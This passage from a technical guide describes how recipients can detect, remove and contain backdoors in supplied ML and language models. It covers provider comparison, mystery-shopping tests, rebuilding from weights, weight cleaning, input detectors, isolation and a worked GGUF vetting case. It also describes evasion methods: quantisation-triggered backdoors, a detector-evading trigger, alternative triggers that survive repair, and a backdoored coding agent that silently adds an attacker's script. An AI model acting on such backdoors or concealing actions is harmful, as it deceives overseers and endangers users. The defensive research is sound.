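2. Record how the model classifies the altered images.
3. For each reference image, fit a simple linear model that estimates how much each part affects the answer.
4. Join these estimates into one long list of numbers. The distance between two models is the distance between their lists.

Sixteen providers give 120 pairs of models. If at least eight providers are honest, at least 28 pairs contain two honest models, and the distances within those pairs should be very similar. The client finds the 28 neighbouring distances with the smallest spread, then uses a statistical test to check whether enough of the primary's distances to the other models belong to that group.

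In each of 15 runs on image classifiers, the researchers simulated eight honest providers and eight malicious ones that each used a different backdoor. The method identified all 120 malicious providers and flagged one of the 120 honest ones as malicious. Its accuracy over all 240 providers was 99.6%, which the paper's abstract wrongly gives as the share of malicious providers identified. In a smaller test, the method was also right about all five providers, which fine-tuned a language model to classify news.

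Even attackers who knew the method and the reference images could not make a backdoored model resemble an honestly trained one closely enough to pass. By contrast, Neural Cleanse missed half the backdoored models when the attacker used a learning rate 100 times smaller for the poisoned data.

#### Cost and assumptions

Checking m stretches of k steps with n providers takes m × k × (n − 1) extra training steps. One of the image jobs had 45 stretches of 2,000 steps, or 90,000 in total. Checking five stretches with eight providers would add 5 × 2,000 × 7 = 70,000 steps, or 78% more training, plus the computation needed to compare the models. If the attacker poisons nine of the 45 stretches, five random checks have a 69% chance of including at least one of them. If the attacker needs to poison only one stretch, the chance is 11%. Checking every stretch with eight providers would take eight times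 as many steps as ordinary training.

The standard version needs at least six honest providers to exceed 95% accuracy, so with eight providers no more than two can be malicious. Jia and colleagues also made it work with three providers by giving each the same job five times, but this requires most of them to be honest. The main method assumes that malicious providers don't cooperate or use the same backdoor.

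It also assumes that the client's data and starting weights are clean. If the data contains poisoned examples, every honest provider's model will learn the same backdoor, and the models will match. In some of the experiments, the starting weights already contained a backdoor, and the honest providers correctly passed because they had not added one. So when a client has a downloaded model fine-tuned this way, a pass does not show that the original model was safe.

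The researchers exclude backdoors in the architecture, software and hardware. Zest also works only for classifiers, and the researchers know of no suitable distance measure for models that generate text or images. Cryptographic methods could in principle prove that a provider followed the agreed training procedure, but they still require too much computation for deep networks.

### Mystery shopping

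*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a consumer protection authority to test a provider covertly. The authority poses as a customer and orders a model. It supplies the training data, knows the full training method, and never deploys the finished model.

The method looks for semantic backdoors, whose trigger is a category of natural inputs outside the model's normal task. For example, a classifier of animals and vehicles might label every picture of fruit as a horse. These backdoors have no sticker or fixed pattern for trigger inversion to reconstruct.

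First, the authority trains 14 clean models and 14 backdoored ones on computers it trusts. It then measures how far the ordered model is from each clean one. For a given image, let z₁ and z₂ be the lists of class scores from two models, before softmax. The distance for that image is

1 − (z₁·z₂)/(|z₁||z₂|)

The cosine distance between two models' lists of scores for an image depends on the proportions of the scores, not their size. The lists (4, 1, 0) and (8, 2, 0) have a distance of 0, while (4, 1, 0) and (1, 4, 0) have a distance of about 0.53. The distance between the models is the standard deviation of these values over many images, which is large if the models agree on most images but differ sharply on some. The ordered model counts as suspicious if its median distance from the clean models exceeds a threshold determined from the authority's own 28 models.

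The choice of images also matters. The authority can use ordinary test images or generate images that the model confidently assigns to a class even though they look unlike its training examples. For a model that labeled fruit as horses, the generated "horses" looked somewhat like fruit.

Berta and colleagues tested each of their 28 models by treating it as the ordered model and comparing it with the other 27. The table shows how many they classified correctly; guessing would get about 14 right. K-Arm is an existing detector that uses trigger inversion. Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs.

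| Models | Ordinary test images | Generated images | K-Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10), normal training | 26 | 26 | 19 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10), adversarial training | 28 | 26 | 13 |
| Larger photographs (Imagenette), normal training | 26 | 25 | 14 |
| Larger photographs (Imagenette), adversarial training | 28 | 26 | 14 |
| Faces of 100 people, normal training | 21 | 15 | not run |

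The authority should therefore order a model with adversarial training, which made the backdoors easier to detect. Even with a score of 28 out of 28, the true accuracy could be as low as about 90%.

Ordinary images did at least as well as generated ones in every row, but a provider who knows the method can defeat them more easily. In another experiment, the provider trained a clean model, then trained a backdoored one to imitate its scores on normal images. The researchers mixed such models with other backdoored and clean ones. With a larger comparison set of 180 models, the test classified about 43 of 50 models correctly using generated images, and about 37 using ordinary ones. Berta and colleagues therefore recommend generated images, but they can't rule out that a provider could find a better way to hide a backdoor.

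The procedure costs about 100 times as much as training one model. The authority can reuse the comparison models and threshold for other providers as long as the task stays secret. A provider who recognises the order can deliver a clean model. A provider who trains for less time than agreed to save money may also look malicious.

A pass covers only the model the authority ordered, so the provider could still plant a backdoor in another customer's model. The authority also can't test a service that trains on the provider's private data, because it can't build the comparison models without that data. For the same reason, it can't test most open-weight models on public hubs, whose developers don't release the training data.

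## Rebuilding, cleaning and isolating a package

Checks are often inconclusive. A recipient who still has doubts can refuse the package, replace most of it, try to clean the weights, check each input as it arrives, or limit the damage a backdoor could do.

### Rebuilding from the weights

To rebuild a package, the recipient keeps the weights and replaces everything else:

1. Extract the arrays of weights into a format that can't run code.
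2. Load them into a trusted implementation of the published architecture.
3. Add the original developer's tokenizer and chat template, or write a template from the developer's documentation.
4. Write the remaining processing code, and compile the model with a compiler from a trusted source.

Existing tools do part of this work. Düzgün's gguf-radar rebuilds a GGUF file without changing its weights, removing malicious templates and bytes stored after the weights. It also clears two other hiding places that Düzgün had reproduced only in the laboratory. The Transformers library can also run GGUF models efficiently, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants* (2026), so a recipient can load the weights there and supply a clean template.

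A trusted implementation loads a fixed list of arrays with fixed sizes. The arrays for TrojanNet's extra layers and the steering vector from the vision-language attack would not be on that list, so the recipient should set the loader to report leftover arrays instead of ignoring them. A drop in accuracy after rebuilding is another warning, because the supplied package may have relied on something the published architecture lacks.

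| Location of the backdoor | After rebuilding |
|---|---|
| Chat template, configuration or processing code | removed |
| Extra branch or trigger detector in the graph | removed |
| Altered network definition | removed, if the trusted definition is clean |
| Malicious compiler | removed |
| Bundled safety detector | removed, if the recipient uses another supplier's |
| Poisoned or edited weights | still there |
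| Weights that become harmful after quantisation or compilation | still there, and rebuilding may activate the backdoor |

Rebuilding therefore removes structural backdoors that survive retraining, but it leaves the weights exactly as the attacker made them.

The last row matters most for quantised language models. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) notes that rounding alone can set off harmful behaviour in these models, with no trigger phrase in the input. *Mind the Gap* (2025) presents a practical attack of this kind on GGUF quantisation. *ReQOR* (2026) is a defence that uses the full-precision model, where the backdoor is still dormant, as a reference. The recipient runs both versions on harmless examples and repairs the internal changes that quantisation caused.

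None of this is possible with a sealed executable. The compiler may have merged operations and rearranged the weights to suit the chip, and the supplier may have encrypted the result. The recipient can't tell which bytes are weights, or which instructions belong to the classifier and which to a trigger check, so they can't extract any part for reuse. The phone models attacked in DeepPayload could be decompiled, but they were not sealed in this sense. The recipient of a sealed executable can still check individual answers or, for a few tasks with a simple mathematical structure, correct them with the method from *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*.

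### Cleaning the weights

Recipients who can read the weights can try to remove a backdoor by fine-tuning the model on clean data, pruning it, or reconstructing a trigger and training the model to ignore it. The results vary widely between backdoors.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested six attacks on vision-language models. When LLaVA was tested on captioning, fine-tuning on clean data left the attack success rate above 83% for five of the six. On Qwen3-VL, it cut one backdoor's success rate to 0.2%, but the model's score on ordinary questions fell from 83.6 to 8.7. Pruning followed by fine-tuning almost eliminated a BadNets backdoor in LLaVA, but a blended-pattern backdoor still worked 86.9% of the time.

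The paper's own method removes the internal directions that the backdoor has taken over. It needed only 64 clean examples to reduce attack success to 0% in every setting. These tests used backdoors planted by fine-tuning, so the method may not work as well on backdoors planted by editing the weights directly.

Fine-tuning on more clean data does not necessarily remove a backdoor. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) studied a backdoor in a retriever, the model that finds documents for a search agent. After fine-tuning on 27,500 clean examples, with or without pruning, answers to questions containing the trigger still scored 23 to 30 points lower than answers to questions without it.

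A defender can also add a harmless backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to ignore it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 experiments with this method. Adding the harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and removing it eliminated almost all the rest. Agents with several backdoors were harder to clean, but training away one known backdoor still removed 52 of 60 others. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses a similar idea, based on internal mechanisms that different backdoors share. Neither method requires the defender to know the attacker's trigger.

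### Reconstructing what the trigger changes

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, repair image classifiers without searching for a trigger in the pixels. They work with the features f that reach the last layer. For each class k, they look for the smallest shift s that would make the model assign every clean image to k. In symbols, they minimise |s|² subject to

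(wₖ − wⱼ)·(f + s) ≥ 0

for every clean image and every other class j, where wₖ and wⱼ are the last-layer weights for the two classes. Suppose "horse" trails "dog" by 3 points on one image and by 5 on another. The shift then has to raise "horse" by at least 5 points relative to "dog", so the most difficult image decides its size.

As with the patches in Neural Cleanse, the backdoor's target class should need an unusually small shift. In a BadNets model trained on CIFAR-10, the target's shift was 2.35 standard deviations below the average across classes, while the next smallest was 0.44 below. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to give the correct label for both f and f + s, which trains it to ignore the change the trigger would cause.

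| Images | Attack success before repair | Attack success after repair | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 99.7% | 2.4% | 93.7% | 92.2% |
| Traffic signs | 99.0% | 2.4% | 94.2% | 93.9% |

These are averages over six attacks on one architecture, ResNet-18. On traffic signs, a rival method called SAU scored slightly higher on the paper's combined measure of attack success and accuracy, although the paper describes its own method as substantially better than its rivals there. Repair reduced accuracy more on a dataset with 200 classes, where removing the BadNets backdoor lowered it from 62.0% to 56.3%.

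The recipient needs the weights and a clean sample equal to 5% of the training data, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. The method also assumes a single target class and a suitable cut-off. Iwahana and colleagues used −2 standard deviations for the two datasets in the table and −3.5 for a third with 200 classes. On that third dataset, a clean model's lowest value was −2.45, so a cut-off of −2 would have wrongly flagged it as backdoored.

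### Other triggers for the same backdoor

These tests measured success with the attacker's original trigger. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) asked whether other triggers could still activate the backdoor after a repair. They took the difference between a model's average internal features for clean and triggered images as the backdoor's direction. They then adjusted each clean image's pixels to push its features in that direction and towards the target class.

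The researchers applied this search to CIFAR-10 models after two kinds of repair. BAN fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons, which weakens those that push its output towards the backdoor's target. NAD fine-tunes the model to imitate a clean "teacher" network. The table shows attack success rates after repair; random guessing among the ten classes would give about 10%.

| Backdoor | BAN: original trigger | BAN: alternative triggers | NAD: original trigger | NAD: alternative triggers |
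|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blended image | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Slight warping | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Different trigger for each input | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Abad and colleagues also fine-tuned models on correctly labeled images that carried the original trigger. This usually reduced the original trigger's success rate to about chance, but alternative triggers made before the fine-tuning often still worked. An attacker might therefore not need to see the fine-tuned weights to make a trigger that works on them.

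The alternative triggers are less convenient than a sticker because the search has to calculate a separate change for each image. The paper also doesn't report how often the same search succeeds on a clean model, which matters because small, carefully chosen changes fool ordinary classifiers too. On backdoored CIFAR-10 models before repair, a search that ignored the backdoor's direction did about as well as one that used it. Some of the 63% to 87% may therefore reflect a weakness that most image classifiers share.

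After a repair, a recipient should search the model for triggers again, because it may still contain a backdoor even if one reconstructed trigger has stopped working. They should also run the same search on a comparable clean model.

### Checking inputs while the model runs

A recipient can also leave the backdoor in place and try to reject inputs that activate it. The supplier should not know which detector the recipient uses, because a supplier who knows this can design a trigger that evades it.

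*NTD* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2021) checks a suspect classifier against a second image model from another source. When the classifier labels an image as an elephant, NTD picks about three clean elephant pictures that the recipient has set aside. The second model extracts features from all the pictures, and NTD rejects the input if its features differ too much from those of the clean pictures. A trigger may make the suspect classifier label a cow as an elephant, but the second model was never trained on that trigger, so the features it extracts are still those of a cow.

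NTD needs only the suspect model's output, so it works with a sealed executable. It accepted 2% of triggered faces and rejected about 1% of genuine ones. For traffic signs, both rates were about 5%, which would be too many rejections for a car. Li and colleagues ran the test by adding triggers to images and assuming that the attack always succeeded, instead of building backdoored models. NTD should also be less accurate when the true class and the attacker's class look alike, such as two speed-limit signs.

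Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *BaDExpert*, derive a detector from the suspect weights. They fine-tune one copy of the model on a small set of deliberately mislabelled clean images. This copy forgets its normal task but still responds to the trigger. They fine-tune another copy on correct labels, which weakens the backdoor. For each input, the detector takes the suspect model's answer and calculates

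score = correctly tuned copy's confidence in that answer / mislabelled copy's confidence in it

For example, if the suspect model correctly calls an image a cat, the two confidences might be 0.90 and 0.03, which gives a score of 30. If a trigger makes it call the cat a dog, they might be 0.10 and 0.95, which gives about 0.1. The detector rejects inputs with low scores.

Across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, BaDExpert reduced the average attack success rate from 97.2% to 5.1% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points. The success rate of one of these attacks, Qi and colleagues' narrow-strip replacement, fell from 99.9% to 0.4%. BaDExpert's average AUC was 99.0%, but it fell to 87.0% against a trigger that Xie and colleagues designed to evade it. That trigger was also less reliable, succeeding 73.5% of the time before any defence. The detector needs to read the model's weights and, in the main tests,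 used about 2,000 clean images.

Newer detectors cover language models:

- BEAT, from *Probe before You Talk* (2025), looks for triggers that make a model comply with harmful requests. It combines each message with a test request and checks whether the message changes the start of the model's reply. It needs only black-box access, but adds a short extra run for every message.
- *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) measures how far the meaning of a reply drifts from normal ones, and compares answers to fixed test questions with a baseline. The paper reports no false positives.
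- *STAR* (2026) examines the model's reasoning for backdoors that act through the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. It takes less than half a second.

All three judge the suspect model by its own responses. NTD uses a model from another source, which is closer to a second opinion, and recipients can do the same for text by asking a second supplier's model the same question. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, calls run-time monitoring "a layer, not a fix", because it flags a backdoor without removing it and some multi-part triggers can evade it.

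### Isolation

Isolation limits what a model can do even if every other check has failed. The recipient runs the model without network access, gives it only the files and tools it needs, and has a person approve consequential actions. How much this helps depends on the backdoor's payload.

| Payload | Effect of isolation |
|---|---|
| An agent downloads and runs a script | Blocking the network or removing the command line stops it |
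| An agent sends out passwords or card details | Blocking all outside connections stops it, if the block covers domain-name lookups |
| A coding agent hides a script in an application | Network rules don't stop it, because the script runs later on other computers; a reviewer may notice it |
| A chatbot prints a harmful command for the user to copy | The user can still run the command elsewhere |
| A classifier gives the wrong label | None |
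| A safety detector accepts harmful content | None |

Either restriction in the first row would have stopped the timdedid attack. Mir2k's printed command needed the model file, so it would have failed on a user's computer if the file had been only on an isolated server, but a command that downloaded the program would have worked.

An agent that shops or reads email needs network access. The recipient can restrict the agent to a short list of addresses, but it may still leak data through any permitted site that accepts messages.

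Human approval works only if the person sees the action itself and not just the agent's account of it. The coding agent in the template experiment added the attacker's script without mentioning it. Approval also fails when the person bases the decision on the model's answer. For example, someone who approves every payment that a backdoored fraud filter passes will approve the attacker's payment too. When a payload corrupts the model's answer, the recipient needs another source of information or a limit on the harm one wrong answer can cause.

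### A worked decision

Suppose an online shop wants an agent that answers customers and proposes refunds. It finds a 4-bit GGUF version of a well-known 8-billion-parameter model. The volunteer who uploaded the file describes it as a plain conversion of the official weights.

#### What to request

The shop asks the volunteer for the exact version of the original weights, the name and version of the conversion tool, its settings, and the calibration file, which the tool uses to identify the weights that matter most. The request is reasonable because Unsloth, which publishes many quantised models, makes its calibration file available. A signature would confirm which account published the package, but not that the conversion was done honestly.

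The shop can examine some of the package before downloading it. Hugging Face's interface returns a GGUF model's architecture and chat template, as it does for ggml-org's *Qwen3.5-0.8B-GGUF*. The shop can also compare the file's hash with those of known malicious files. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, did this to confirm, without downloading the model, that the timdedid copy on Ollama was identical to one of the malicious files. Ollama's page for that copy showed 173 downloads.

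#### What to rebuild

The shop downloads the official 16-bit weights (about 16 gigabytes) and quantises them with a clean copy of the same tool. With the same version, settings and calibration file, the resulting arrays should match the volunteer's.

If the volunteer won't share the settings, the shop can only check that each weight is a plausible rounding of the original. If the tool rounds to multiples of 0.02, for example, an official weight of 0.113 could become 0.10 or 0.12, but 0.08 would be suspicious. This check can miss an attack that only changes which way weights are rounded. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) mentions compromised tools that manipulate the direction of rounding, and a model with 8 billion weights gives an attacker many roundings to manipulate.

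#### What to test

The shop gives the official model and the 4-bit version the same prompts and looks for harmful behaviour that only the 4-bit version shows. *ReQOR* suggests looking for inserted content, refusals of harmless requests, and compliance with harmful ones. The shop should test the exact file it will use. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) explains that coarser rounding can give an attacker more freedom, so testing an 8-bit version would not be enough.

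Unsloth gives its quantised and 16-bit models the same 300 prompts and compares the first 32 tokens of their answers. The shop can do the same to find general damage, but 300 prompts would probably not include a rare trigger, so the shop also runs Microsoft's trigger scanner on the 4-bit model.

If the volunteer had described the model as fine-tuned, its weights would differ from the official ones even without a backdoor. The shop could try the screening method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), which compares the changes in a model's weights with those in clean fine-tuned models. In one test, it detected all 50 backdoored models and flagged none of six clean ones. Because the test included only six clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 39%.

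#### When to refuse

Suppose the volunteer's template has four extra lines, and 288 of the file's 290 arrays match the shop's own conversion. The volunteer says the extra lines fix tool calls. The shop doesn't have to decide whether to believe this, because it will use the official template. The two arrays that don't match matter more. The shop should refuse the file unless the volunteer names a setting that produces the same numbers when the shop converts the model with it.

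The shop should also refuse the file if it contains unexplained bytes, needs custom code for a standard architecture, or shows harmful behaviour that the official model doesn't. Refusing does little harm, since the shop has already made its own copy.

That copy could still contain a backdoor from the original developer. The shop therefore gives the agent read access to the current customer's orders and no internet connection. A person checks the order records before approving any refund above £50, and smaller refunds have a daily limit because a trigger could otherwise produce hundreds of them. A hospital should not let the same model choose drug doses without an independent check, even if the model passed every test, because isolation can't prevent a wrong dose.
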